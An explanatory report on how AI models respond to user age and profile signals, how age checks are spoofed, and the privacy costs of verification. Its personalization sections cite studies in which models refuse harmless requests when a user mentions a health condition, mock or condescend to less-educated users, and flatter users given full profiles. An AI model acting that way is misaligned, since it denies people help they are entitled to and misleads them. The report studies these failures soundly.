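Like a stated age, a stated illness doesn't always change the answer. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces U-SafeBench, a test built around requests that are harmless from most people but dangerous from some. For example, answering "How long can a person go without eating?" could harm someone with anorexia. The test has 157 user profiles, which describe medical conditions or criminal records, and 1,507 requests that are unsafe for the user who makes them. Each model saw the profile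 with the request and passed if it refused.

On average, the 18 models refused only 18.6% of these requests. They refused more often when an answer might assist a crime (42.7%) than when it might harm the user's mental health (16.7%) or physical health (10.3%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest overall refusal rate, at 63.8%, while GPT-4o refused 31.9%.

The models that refused more of the dangerous requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The researchers repeated some of the requests with a user profile, such as that of a healthy man with no criminal record. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fulfilled 69.5% of these repeated requests. Llama 3.1 70B fulfilled 94.9%, but it refused only 18.4% of the dangerous requests.

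Some models did better when the researchers first asked them to list what they should avoid saying to the user, then had them answer with that list in view. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate for dangerous requests rose to 83.5%, and it fulfilled slightly more of the harmless ones. The average across 15 models rose only from 21.3% to 28.0%, and several models got worse. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates don't describe current ones.

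Refusal is also a crude measure of safety. U-SafeBench requires a model to refuse when someone with depression wants to buy margarita ingredients, a refusal that many people with depression would find insulting. A model could also fail the test for answering the question about going without food, even if it added a careful warning and asked how the user was eating.

### Asking instead of guessing

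A model can also ask the user for a missing fact, although models rarely do. The question can be about whatever matters to the request, so the model isn't limited to the values of a predefined signal.

*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that accept images, including GPT-5, on 5,181 scenarios. Each combined a real photograph, a question and a user profile. For instance, a user with a nut allergy might send a photo of baklava. When the profile was hidden, the models answered directly in 86 to 99% of cases, and reasoning models were no more likely than the others to ask a question first. Without the profile, no model scored above 2.6 out of 5 for safety in any of the 12 subjects, though all of them did better when they were given it.

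The mood of the photo also affected the scores more than the tone of the text did. A gloomy image made the models more cautious, while a pleasant one could weaken their response to a worrying message. This could matter in the calorie app, where a teenager might send a bright photo of a salad with a message that hints at starvation.

A system that asks for missing facts can recover much of the benefit of a full profile. Wu and colleagues built one that checks, before answering, whether it knows enough about the user to answer safely, and asks for another fact if it doesn't. They used simulations to work out good orders of questions in advance, and the system follows the order that worked for the most similar request. They report that the average score rose from 2.86 to 3.77, with an average of 2.7 questions per user. The check alone raised it to 3.56, so most of the improvement came from recognizing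 that something was missing, and less from choosing the order of the questions.

Sun and colleagues instead trained a small, separate program to predict when a model needs more information before it answers. Given one question that needed more information and one that didn't, the program scored the first higher about 98% of the time, compared with 76 to 82% for general-purpose models asked to make the same judgment. But the researchers generated the questions with AI, and real users' questions may be harder to sort.

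Asking users about themselves works best when they want a safe answer, as someone with a nut allergy does. It might help the calorie app to ask whether the user has ever had an eating disorder, but the app should not ask this of someone who only wants to log a sandwich, and a teenager who wants the diet has a reason to answer "no".

### When a profile makes answers worse

A model that can distinguish between users may also treat some of them worse for no good reason. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, found this in GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. They put short user biographies before 1,817 multiple-choice questions on science and common misconceptions, all of which had the same right answer whoever was asking.

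All three models were less accurate on the misconceptions when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. Claude refused to answer less educated non-native speakers almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. About 44% of its refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking, and some replies imitated broken English.

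The researchers acknowledged that their biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect. All three models are old, but tests of newer models have found related problems, which affect what a developer should send.

Personal details can make a model more cautious than the user needs. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, gave AI agents harmful tasks and harmless versions of them. A short biography of the user generally made the agents refuse more, and mentioning a mental health condition often increased refusals further, even for harmless tasks. The effect of the condition was modest, and not all of it remained significant after statistical correction. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026), six models gave more cautious and avoidant advice about social situations when the user disclosed autism. Autistic adults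 found this helpful in some situations and patronizing in others, depending on what they wanted to achieve.

**Stereotypes.** A profile can make a model treat a person as a typical member of a group. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) found that demographic profiles made five of seven models more accurate on average, but only by making their answers to people in the same group more alike. GPT-5.1 scored 80.8% on the paper's measure of this effect. Real conversation history partly reversed the effect, and helped most where the stereotyping was worst. Given an age bracket, a model might similarly give every 15-year-old the answer it associates with 15-year-olds, including one preparing for a university mathematics exam.

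**Narrower answers and more flattery**

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how many useful items a model's answers included and how well the model resisted simply agreeing with the user. Higher scores are better on both.

| Model | Information about the user | Useful items | Resistance to flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | None | 87.4 | 76.2 |
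| GPT-5.4 | Full profile | 34.2 | 10.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Retrieved memories | 66.4 | 72.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | None | 83.0 | 52.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Full profile | 35.1 | 6.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Retrieved memories | 41.5 | 50.6 |

The full profile did far more damage than memories retrieved for each request. It also led Claude Haiku 4.5 to bring up irrelevant personal details, which the retrieved memories almost never did. For the calorie app, this suggests including a limit on weight-loss plans with requests about diet, and leaving the user's health history out of requests for help with its settings.

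Personal details can also make a model less cautious. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that harmless memories about users made some assistants more willing to fulfil harmful requests, because they suggested an innocent reason for asking.

A model can treat users differently even when it receives no profile, because the way a person writes is also a signal. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) rewrote real requests for writing help at different levels of English fluency and gave them to 34 open-weight models (models that anyone can download). The models' answers reflected the vocabulary and style of the requests, though not their spelling mistakes. The least fluent requests got substantially worse answers than the most fluent ones. A 13-year-old who writes clumsily could be at the same disadvantage, whether or not the app sends an age.

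The form of the signal matters as well. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared several ways of conveying the same fact about a user, including a direct statement, a name and a chat history. The average answers for each group were similar across cues, but the differences between groups depended on the cue. A developer who has tested a model with the sentence "the user is 13 to 15" therefore can't assume that it will respond the same way when it infers that age from a conversation.

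## False signals: spoofing, shared devices and error

An age signal helps only if it is true. If a phone reports that a 13-year-old is an adult, the child may be worse off than if the app had received no age and used cautious settings.

Spoofing means causing a layer to hold false information about the user, usually with intent to deceive. False information can also come from a borrowed tablet or a classifier's mistake. *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem* (Ma, Dumaru and colleagues, 2026) reviews 85 publications on checking children's ages and divides the process into the evidence, the person or software that evaluates it, the resulting claim, and the decision based on that claim. The claim alone doesn't show whether it came from a government ID or a typed birth date.

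### How a false fact gets in

| Source of the false fact | Layer exposed | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A child or parent enters a wrong birth date | Operating system, app store or application, whichever asked | Remarks about school in a conversation, or a different age on another account |
| A child borrows an adult's device or account | Every layer that relies on the device or account | A sudden change in writing or hours of use |
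| A face scan accepts a disguise, a fake image or another person's face | The layer that ordered the scan | A repeat scan, or months of childlike use |
| A VPN masks the user's location | An application or model provider that relies on the network address | The device's own location, or the country of the store account |
| Modified software reports a false age or location | An application that trusts the device | The store's or application's own records |
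| The user types a false claim to the model | Model provider | An age signal, if the developer passes it on |
| A classifier makes a mistake | The layer that runs the classifier | An appeal, or stronger evidence from another layer |

False information spreads further when it is stored on the device than when it is entered in a single app. If a child types a false birth date into the calorie app, only that app has the wrong age, but a false date entered during phone setup reaches every app that requests the age. Rescorla and colleagues point out that a child could ask an adult to lift a device's restrictions for social media, then use the same device for adult content, which the adult had not agreed to.

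Adults can defeat many checks for a child by lending a credit card or setting up the child's phone as their own. Rescorla and colleagues cite an Australian poll in which 34% of parents said they would probably find a way for their child to keep using social media. To prevent this, a service would have to check the user's face or another physical trait at every use, which would take up everyone's time and reduce their privacy.

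A user can also withhold evidence. If an app treated users as adults whenever their face scan failed, a child could get in by sending an unreadable photo. A service that has to keep minors out must therefore restrict each user until it has established their age.

Children have less reason to cheat when a service gives them safer settings instead of shutting them out, as long as the settings don't make the service worse for them. A teenager might use a chatbot's teenage version for months and look for a way around it only when it refuses to plan a strict diet.

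### Closed phones, open computers and text

How well a device resists spoofing depends largely on how much control the user has over its software. On an iPhone, people can normally install only software that Apple has approved, so an app's developer can be fairly sure that an age range came from Apple's system and that a video came from the phone's camera. On a PC running Linux, the user can replace almost any part of the system, including the parts that report an age or supply the camera's video. School-managed laptops fall somewhere in between.

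Open computers also weaken checks that run on a company's server. The server checks a face in video that the user's computer sends, and software on that computer may have generated the video. Few teenagers could write such software, but Rescorla and colleagues note that once someone has built such a tool, less skilled users soon get it.

A closed phone doesn't stop a child from using somebody else's phone or getting an older or imported device that doesn't enforce age limits.

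Text is the easiest evidence to fake once, because anyone can type "I'm 34", but keeping up the pretence for months is harder. Suppose one in every 50 of a teenager's messages contains a clear clue to their age, such as a mention of homeroom, and that clues occur independently. The chance of seeing no clue is about 82% over ten messages (0.98¹⁰) and about 2% over 200. To hide their age, the teenager would have to leave ordinary remarks about lessons and parents out of every conversation.

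The two kinds of evidence complement each other. A phone can supply an age when the user first opens an app, before the model has any conversation to go on. For this reason, Rescorla and colleagues consider behavior better as a backup than as the main check. But the phone may supply the same false birth date for years, while evidence from conversations accumulates.

### What children do in practice

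Most of the evidence on circumvention comes from social media and adult sites. Internet Matters' *The Online Safety Act*, a report on British families, draws on focus groups and a survey of 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents. Euronews (2026) reports that 46% of the children thought age checks were easy to bypass and 17% thought they were difficult, while 32% said they had tried to bypass one.

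Companies that sell age checks dispute the alarming reading of these figures. In *Response to Internet Matters report*, their trade body AVPA notes that the most common method was a false birth date, which 13% of children reported, followed by someone else's login (9%) and someone else's device (8%). A form that accepts any date doesn't check age, so the 13% figure doesn't measure how well face scans or ID checks work. In the survey, 26% of parents had let their child bypass a check, and 17% had helped.

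AVPA also objects to the attention given to a 12-year-old whose disguise led a face scan to estimate his age as 15. Internet Matters confirmed to AVPA that such stories came only from the focus groups, so they show that a scan can fail but not how often.

It is unclear whether the survey's 7% figure for VPNs refers to all the children, as AVPA reads it, or only to those who had bypassed a check, as Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) presents it. In a sample of this size, the first reading means roughly 90 children and the second roughly 30.

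Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, has firmer evidence on adult sites because it tracked what children did on their devices. Between October 2025 and March 2026, 8% of its panel of 8- to 14-year-olds visited a pornography service in a given month. Half of these children visited only services with age checks. About 87% of all visits lasted under 30 seconds, and just seeing the age check counted as a visit. The short visits suggest that many children were turned away or were moving from site to site looking for one without a check. Children did reach services without checks, which made up 47% of those they visited.

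A child can get around an age check without giving false information by using a service that doesn't ask for their age. With AI models, that would mean using another chatbot or running an open model on their own computer.

Five of the children visited pornography services both before and after the UK's rules took effect in July 2025. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight. Five children are too few to generalize from, and Pornhub stopped accepting new UK users in February 2026, during the second period. Ofcom (2026) has since begun investigating whether Pornhub's owner, Aylo, has met its duty to keep children away from pornography. AVPA cites the same fall in *Why “Device-Only” age checks are a False Choice for lawmakers* (2026), but wrongly describes it as a fall in visits to "major non-compliant adult sites".

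Dating apps did less well, even though all four that Ofcom studied used face scans. About 12% of 15- to 17-year-olds who were online visited at least one of the three most popular dating apps in December 2025, the same share as in May, before the rules took effect. Those who visited an app spent one to four hours there on average that month, so some had probably got past the age checks. The samples were small (193 teenagers in May and 118 in December). Two of the four services had no liveness detection, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. The services have since begun to improve their checks.

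The apps rarely noticed when a minor had passed the check. Of the users who had completed a check, they later identified fewer than 0.04% as under 18. This is more likely due to poor later detection than to near-perfect face scans, because so many older teenagers were still on the apps.

The UK evidence on VPNs is less clear. Ofcom estimates that daily users rose from 1.2 million before the rules to 2.2 million, but it can't tell how many are children. In its survey of 11- to 17-year-olds, 5% said they had used a VPN in the past six months to reach content or features meant for older people, though others may not have wanted to admit doing so.

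### Australia's ban on under-16s

Many platforms do little checking under Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, so children can keep using them. Barnes, Hall and colleagues surveyed 408 adolescents just before the ban and again about three months after it began (*Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, 2026). More than 85% of those under 16 were still using the restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts. Depending on the platform, 24 to 39% reported having to state their age and 13 to 27% uploading a picture of themselves. Between 15 and 19% had used a fake account.

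The researchers compared self-reported social media use among participants just under and just over 16 and found no clear difference. But they had designed the study to detect a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect. Reported daily use did fall from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds, while it rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16.

A larger study supports this. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, is following more than 4,000 children and families for two years, and published its first report, *Early days, early insights*, in 2026. The share of children with accounts fell from 52% to 42% in three months, according to Reuters, carried by FBC News (2026). Use fell less, from 86% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Most Australian teens are still on social media*. Presumably, some children who lost their accounts still watched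 videos without logging in or used someone else's account.

In *BMJ publishes research confirming age assurance is not being deployed in Australia*, AVPA argues that platforms had barely begun to check ages, so the ban has not had a fair test. AVPA notes that only 2 to 3% of under-16s reported using a VPN or similar tool. Its members would profit from more checks, but eSafety also blamed weak checks for letting most children keep or recreate their accounts. The Australian results are strong evidence against self-declaration. They are weaker evidence about face scans or ID checks, because too few children had to pass one.

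For the calorie app, false birth dates and borrowed accounts are a much greater practical risk than forged videos. A developer could spend heavily on detecting fake faces and still treat thousands of children as adults because the accounts are in their parents' names.

### A classifier applied to a million accounts

A classifier mislabels some users even when nobody tries to deceive it. Suppose an AI company has 1,000,000 accounts, 10% of which belong to minors. Its classifier catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. These figures are assumptions.

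The company has 900,000 users who are adults and 100,000 who are minors. The classifier flags 90,000 of the minors and misses 10,000. It also wrongly flags 5% of the adults, which comes to 45,000 people because adults so outnumber minors. Adults therefore hold a third of the 135,000 flagged accounts.

That share depends heavily on the proportion of users who are minors. If 1% of accounts belonged to minors, the same classifier would catch 9,000 minors and flag 49,500 adults, so about 85% of flagged accounts would belong to adults. If half of accounts belonged to minors, the share would be about 5%. Zhang and colleagues detected minors from dialogue in a test with equal numbers of minors and adults. Such a test makes flags look more reliable than they would be on a service used mostly by adults.

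The next table shows the effect of moving the score threshold above which an account counts as a minor's. It assumes that the classifier's scores for minors and adults follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced to produce the 90% and 5% figures above.

| Minors caught | Adults wrongly flagged | Minors missed | Number of adults flagged | Adults among flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.9% | 20,000 | 17,000 | 17% |
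| 90% | 5% | 10,000 | 45,000 | 33% |
| 95% | 10% | 5,000 | 90,000 | 49% |
| 99% | 27% | 1,000 | 247,000 | 71% |

As a system catches a larger share of minors, it restricts more adults for each extra minor caught. Raising the share from 80% to 90% restricts about three more adults per extra minor, going from 90% to 95% restricts nine, and going from 95% to 99% restricts 39.

Restricting nine adults to protect one more teenager may be reasonable if the flag only makes the model more careful about extreme diets, but it is hard to defend if the flag closes accounts.

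Face scans involve the same choice. Because they can't reliably separate a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old, Ofcom wants services to set a "challenge age" above the legal limit and ask anyone who looks younger for another proof. When the limit is 18, this mostly affects young adults, many of whom have ID, but when it is 16, it affects people who often don't. Telecompaper's *Ofcom recommends photo ID needed for social media age checks* reports that Ofcom has identified face scans, banking checks, digital ID and photo ID as the four methods for checks at 16, and that 16- and 17-year-olds without photo ID will probably have to take action.

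Ofcom has also found signs that classifiers already in use miss many children. It asked four social media services that infer age from behavior how many users they were protecting as children, and compared their answers with its own estimates of how many children used each service. Some services' figures were consistently lower than Ofcom's. This may be partly because Ofcom's estimates included people who weren't logged in. Ofcom still wants these services to replace or supplement their classifiers unless they can show that the classifiers are highly effective.

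### When the device and the conversation disagree

Suppose a phone reports that its user is "18 or over", but the user of a calorie app mentions Year 8 homework and asks for a diet of 900 calories a day. The user may be a child who is using a parent's phone or who entered a false birth date at setup. The phone's report may also be correct, and the user may be a parent pasting in a child's question, a teacher, or a novelist writing dialogue.

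The app's developer needs a rule for such cases. To compare possible rules, we can add an age signal from the device to the earlier example of a million accounts and a classifier. We assume the signal reports 60% of minors as minors and the other 40% as adults, because of false birth dates and borrowed phones. We also assume that it reports 1% of adults as minors and that its errors are independent of the classifier's.

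| Rule | Minors treated as adults | Adults treated as minors |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the device | 40,000 | 9,000 |
| Follow the classifier | 10,000 | 45,000 |
| Restrict if either indicates a minor | 4,000 | 54,000 |
| Restrict only if both do | 46,000 | 450 |
| Follow the device, but restrict if the conversation gives strong evidence of a minor | 8,000 | 26,000 |

"Strong evidence" here means the stricter threshold, at which the classifier catches only 80% of minors. Using the classifier at this threshold together with the device signal misses fewer minors and wrongly flags fewer adults than using the classifier alone at its usual threshold. The device signal identifies many of the minors the classifier misses, and the stricter threshold keeps many adults from being wrongly flagged.

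The independence assumption makes every rule that restricts a user based on either source look more effective than it is, because a teenager who entered a false birth date may also write like an adult on purpose. In the worst case, the device would report an adult for every minor the classifier missed. Restricting if either source indicates a minor would then miss 10,000 minors instead of 4,000, and the rule based on strong evidence would miss 20,000 instead of 8,000.

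The app could also ask for a better check when the sources conflict. At the classifier's usual threshold, about 81,000 users would have an adult signal from the device but be flagged by the classifier, and 45,000 of them would be adults. If everyone completed the check and it never failed, the app would miss only 4,000 minors and restrict 9,000 adults. In practice, some adults would refuse the check and some minors would get help passing it. Ofcom found that all four services that infer age from behavior may already ask for a face scan, ID or other proof when a user's behavior contradicts their stated age. It also says such services must protect everyone they haven't yet determined to be an adult, even users who declared themselves over 18.

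If the age signal includes its source, a user's remark about being in Year 8 should outweigh an adult age typed at setup, but perhaps not one from a recent ID check. Even a verified age doesn't show who is using the phone now.

When a user's casual remark conflicts with the age their phone reports, a developer can let the remark make the model more careful, but should require better evidence before making it less careful. A user whose phone reports "13 to 15" has a reason to lie and type "I'm actually 30", since the claim would unlock more, while a user whose phone reports an adult gains nothing by mentioning being 13 and may lose something. The developer should also require better evidence when someone claims to be a nurse in order to get information about overdoses.

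If one conversation sounds like a child's and the previous 50 didn't, a child has most likely borrowed the phone. The app can decline a request for a diet plan and use teenage settings for that conversation without changing the owner's account. Childlike conversations over several weeks are a better reason to change the account or ask for proof of age.

When a phone's signal says the user is an adult but the conversation suggests a child, normally only the app's developer can detect the conflict, because it has both the signal and the conversation. A small developer may have no classifier for estimating age from conversations, but the model provider could return a warning with its reply, such as "this user may be under 16", for the developer to compare with the phone's signal. The developer could then correct its own record where the law lets it override the signal, but the phone would still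 send the adult signal to every other app.

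## Privacy: what each layer learns and can leak

Combining a phone's age signal with clues from conversations catches more mistakes, but it also gives more companies facts about the user. The privacy risk depends on what additional data each company must collect, who receives the result, and what thieves could steal.

### What each layer holds

The table lists verification firms separately, because an app that checks ages itself usually hires one.

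| Holder | What it must collect | What it already has | Who receives the result | What a breach could expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system (California) | An age or birth date | Account details, often including the birth date | Every app that requests the bracket | Names with birth dates |
| App store (Texas) | Evidence of age, a link to a parent, the parent's approvals | Payment details, a list of downloads | Developers of the apps the user downloads | Family links, a child's apps, any documents the store kept |
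| Application | The age bracket | In the calorie app, messages, weight and meals | Possibly the model provider | A child's age bracket beside their health data |
| Verification firm | An ID scan or a selfie | Usually nothing | The application | Documents and faces, perhaps with the services each person used |
| Model provider, in its own chatbot | Nothing new, if it estimates age from use | Conversations and account history | Its own model | Conversations, with an estimated age attached |

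A device vendor can often work from information it already has. Apple's *Age Range for Apps & Privacy* explains that the phone calculates the user's age range from the birth date in their Apple account. The phone also records which apps requested the range and what it sent them. It syncs this record between the user's devices with end-to-end encryption, so Apple can't read it. The app receives the range without the user's name, but the developer can store it with whatever else it knows about the user.

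A breach at Apple or Google could expose a huge number of birth dates, but the companies already held most of them before any age-signal law existed. The bigger change is that many more companies learn a user's age range. California requires even the developer of a calculator app to request it. Winecoff and Cooper propose that operating systems supply it only to apps with a legal duty to act on it. They cite research showing that apps aimed at teenagers often collect especially large amounts of data.

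A verification firm usually has no information about a user to begin with, so it asks for a document or an image of their face. Rescorla and colleagues write that the firm learns who the user is and which service they want to use, while the service learns only whether the user is old enough. Nothing technical prevents the two from comparing records, and the user can't tell whether they do. Rescorla and colleagues also cite a study in which the five largest firms held over 70% of the US market, so a few companies could follow a person from site to site. If the market had more firms, each would see less of a person's activity, but people would have to trust more of them with their documents.

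Georgia Tech's *Online Age Checks Create a Pointless Privacy Risk* reports that one leading age-verification firm shares face photos and device fingerprints with third parties. It also found that most websites that require age verification don't enforce it.

A model provider that estimates age from conversations collects no documents, but it analyzes every user's conversations, including those of adults, for as long as they use the chatbot. Knodel, Scalone and colleagues (2026) note in *Age Verification Architecture* that this kind of profiling reuses data a platform already holds and creates no new category of data. The provider does already have the messages, but the estimated age is new information about the user. If the estimate relies on patterns over months, the provider also has a reason to keep months of records, which can reveal far more than age, including the user's health.

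Estimation greatly reduces the number of people who have to show a document. In the earlier example of a million accounts, the classifier flagged 135,000. If only those users had to prove their age, the other 865,000 would not have to show anything. But 45,000 of the flagged users were adults, who would have to hand over an ID or a selfie to correct the provider's mistake.

### Two thefts of identity documents

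Discord, a chat service, used an outside company, 5CA, to review appeals about users' ages. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (October 2025) reported that intruders may have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. They may also have taken names, usernames, email addresses and IP addresses, which could connect a pseudonymous account to a real person.

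The attackers claimed to have 2.1 million IDs. Discord disputed the figure and called it part of an extortion attempt, and 5CA denied that anyone had compromised its systems, according to BeyondMachines (2025). Biometric Update calls the case over-retention, because no age-assurance law anywhere requires a company to store ID documents or face photos. A reviewer may need to see a driving licence to decide an appeal, but the company can delete the image afterwards.

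A much larger theft came to light on September 1, 2026. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that a dark web service was selling scans of what it claimed were more than 153 million US and Canadian driving licences. The total grew by nearly 400,000 in a day, which suggested the theft was still going on.

Krebs, who runs the site, traced the scans through their timestamps. He asked more than a dozen friends and relatives for permission to search for their licences, and found nine of the licences. All nine owners had travelled on or very close to the dates on their scans, and several had handed their licence to the car rental company Hertz. A security researcher's scan dated from a trip to Las Vegas, where a cannabis shop had scanned his licence. The verification company IDScan.net had named both businesses as customers, and soon confirmed a breach.

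The number of victims is still uncertain. Whittaker (2026), in *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*, reports that IDScan's filing with the state of Illinois gave a preliminary estimate of 13 to 15 million people. Gonzales (2026), in *IDScan Breach Filing*, gives 13 million. Repeat scans of the same people might explain part of the gap between these estimates and the sellers' figure of 153 million. But IDScan hasn't seen the full set of stolen data and didn't explain how it reached its estimate.

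The dates suggest that IDScan's systems held scans for a long time. The company's *Notification of Data Security Incident* (2026) says the intruders had access between April 4 and September 2, 2026, but the scan of Krebs's licence dated from June 2025. Either the scan was still on the company's servers about ten months later, or the intruders got in earlier than the company believes. The notice also says that customers chose what to collect and store on the platform, so they may be partly responsible for the scans being kept.

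These businesses scanned licences in person, and some of the checks had nothing to do with age, so the case is weak evidence of how carefully online age-check firms handle documents. But it shows why a collection of scans attracts thieves. A stolen scan is much more useful than a stolen age bracket because a licence can help someone open a line of credit in another person's name, and a photo with an address can help a violent partner find someone who has fled.

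### How a bracket reveals a birthday

Even an age bracket can reveal an exact birth date if an app reads it often enough. Suppose the calorie app reads California's bracket every day. The phone returns "13 to 15" on May 3 and "16 to 17" on May 4. If the phone has the right birth date, the user turned 16 on May 4, which gives the app their full birth date.

paulj (2026), in *Parental supervision required*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, points out how little this takes. The app only has to store the last bracket it received and the date it asked. An app that asks once a month can still narrow the birth date to about 30 days, compared with the roughly 1,100 possible dates within the "13 to 15" bracket.

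If ages are spread evenly, about a third of the users in that bracket turn 16 within a year, and half of those in the "16 to 17" bracket turn 18. A developer that read the bracket daily could therefore collect many teenagers' birth dates without asking for them. Adults no longer change brackets, so this leak affects only minors, the people the law is meant to protect.

Apple updates the age range it shares with an app once a year, so the app learns only that the user crossed the boundary at some point in the past year. This mostly prevents the app from working out the user's exact birth date.

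A developer might be able to narrow down a user's age by changing the age boundaries between requests. For example, an app could send Apple's interface the boundaries 13, 16 and 18 and receive the range 13 to 15. If it then sent 13, 15 and 18 and received 15 to 17, the developer could work out that the user is 15, even though both ranges meet Apple's two-year minimum.

Apple's privacy page describes some protection against this. Users who have chosen Ask First see a new prompt. If sharing is set to Always, the phone notifies the user when the new range is more precise than the old one. Here both ranges cover three years, so there might be no notice. Google allows only one change of boundaries a year, which makes the method much slower.

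### A bracket as part of a fingerprint

A company can often recognize a device without knowing its owner's name. It combines ordinary details, such as the browser version and language settings, into a device fingerprint. *How Unique is Whose Web Browser?* collected such details from 8,400 people in the United States. About 60% of them had a unique combination of 13 details, according to a summary by Lantern.

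An age bracket can help to single out some of the rest. Suppose 40 users of an app share a fingerprint, and their ages match the earlier example, in which 85% of users are adults and 5% are 13 to 15. A signal of "adult" leaves 34 candidates, while "13 to 15" leaves only two. The adult signal carries log₂(1/0.85), or about 0.2 bits, and the teenager's carries log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits. The app's average of 0.85 bits therefore understates how much the signal reveals about a teenager.

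A full birth date reveals more. The blog post *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* calculates that a birthday without the year carries about 8.5 bits of information. It also cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that a zip code, sex and birth date are enough to identify 87% of the US population. A calorie app usually asks for the user's sex to calculate their energy needs, and it may know roughly where they live. If it also worked out a teenager's birth date from two bracket readings, it might be able to find their name in another database.

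### Proving an age without showing it

Cryptography offers a way to prove an age without handing over a document each time. The user gets an anonymous credential, a digital counterpart of an ID card, and their phone uses it to make a zero-knowledge proof. This proves that a statement such as "over 18" is true and reveals nothing else. The process has four steps:

1. **Issue.** A government office, bank or age-check firm establishes the user's age once. It puts the birth date into a credential and adds a digital signature, which only the issuer can produce but anyone can check.
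2. **Store.** The user's phone keeps the credential in a digital wallet.
3. **Prove.** When an app asks whether the user is over 18, the wallet creates a proof of two things: that it holds a credential with a valid signature from an accepted issuer, and that the birth date inside is at least 18 years ago. The proof contains neither the birth date nor the signature.
4. **Check.** The app verifies the proof with the issuer's public key, a number that the issuer has published. It doesn't have to contact the issuer, which therefore doesn't learn about the visit.

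A smaller problem shows how a proof can work without revealing the secret. Suppose a wallet must prove that it holds a secret number, 7. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 23. The public knows that 2 raised to the secret number leaves a remainder of 13.

The wallet picks a random number, 4, and sends 2⁴ = 16. The app replies with a random challenge, 3. The wallet multiplies the challenge by its secret, 7, and adds its random number, which gives 3 × 7 + 4 = 25. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps in this arithmetic, so the wallet can send 25 − 22 = 3. The app checks that 2³ matches 16 × 13³. Both leave a remainder of 8, so the proof succeeds.

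A wallet that didn't know the secret could prepare a correct answer for only one of the 11 possible challenges. The answer doesn't reveal the secret, because the random number masks it. With numbers this small, anyone could find the 7 by trial and error, so real systems use very large ones. These systems also prove much longer statements about a signature and a date.

Lueks and colleagues list three properties that a private credential needs. The user must be able to disclose one fact without revealing others. The issuer must not be able to find out where the user shows the credential, so a bank that issued one couldn't learn that a customer had visited a gambling site. Services that receive proofs must not be able to use them to recognize a returning user or build a profile.

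Some simpler systems lack the second property. The issuer gives the phone a batch of single-use vouchers, each with a serial number and a statement that the holder is over 18. Services can't link two visits through the vouchers if the phone uses a new one each time. But if a service shares a voucher's serial number with the issuer, the issuer can look up who received it.

### The European and Google systems

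The EU's planned digital identity wallet must have all three properties. But in March 2026, according to Lueks and colleagues, five member states were piloting a smaller wallet for age checks that did not guarantee unlinkability. Its users would therefore have to rely partly on the companies and authorities involved not to trace their visits.

Google's system, proposed in 2025, does not require governments to issue a separate age credential. The phone can make a zero-knowledge proof directly from the digital information already in modern passports and ID cards. Lueks and colleagues warned that the system was highly complex, relied on very recent cryptography, and had not yet been checked enough by other cryptographers.

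By July 2026, Winecoff and Cooper were citing the European and Google systems as early deployments. They want laws to require such techniques as they mature, wherever they suit the system. Never giving a service the user's birth date prevents misuse more reliably than a company's promise to delete or ignore the data, which is hard for outsiders to check.

### What a proof of age can't do

A proof shows that the phone holds an adult's credential, but an adult can unlock the phone and hand it to a child. Unlinkability makes such sharing harder to detect, because a service can't tell from the proofs whether a whole class of teenagers is using the same adult's credential.

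A proof also cannot help people who have no document to start from. Lueks and colleagues cite an estimate that 11% of US adults and 60% of 15- to 19-year-olds have no driving licence or similar photo ID. These people could get a credential through a bank or a face scan instead, though face scans are unreliable for people close to an age limit.

Making age checks more private may also make them more common. If proving an age takes one tap and reveals almost nothing, website operators have less reason to avoid asking for proof. The same technology can prove other facts about a person, and Lueks and colleagues warn that governments or companies could use it to exclude people by nationality, gender or residence status.

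Zero-knowledge proofs also offer limited protection if the user is logged in. The calorie app already has an email address and months of meals, so hiding the user's name in the age proof adds little privacy. If the app asks for a new proof of the user's age bracket every day, it can still detect the day the user turns 16. The proofs help most when the user would otherwise be anonymous, such as someone who visits a website without an account.

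### Two comparisons of the options

Lueks and colleagues compare three arrangements, mainly for keeping minors away from harmful material. They advise against having an outside firm check age when a user tries to access a service, because the firm almost unavoidably learns which service it is. They make an exception for services that infer age from their own data, as OpenAI does in ChatGPT, because no other company has to learn about the visit.

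Lueks and colleagues see no new privacy risk in device-based checks if the phone itself examines the document or face, and services find the signal easy to use. But a service can't tell whether the phone's report is true, and Apple and Google gain power. A credential-based system doesn't require the service to trust the phone, but it is more complicated to build.

They recommend parental controls on the device first, age checks on the device second, and credentials with strong privacy guarantees third. They reason that children can get around intrusive checks in the same ways as mild ones, for example with a VPN or an adult's help, so it is better to accept slightly less reliability in return for much less harm to privacy. If criminal law forbids giving certain material to minors, as with pornography, they regard credentials as the minimum.

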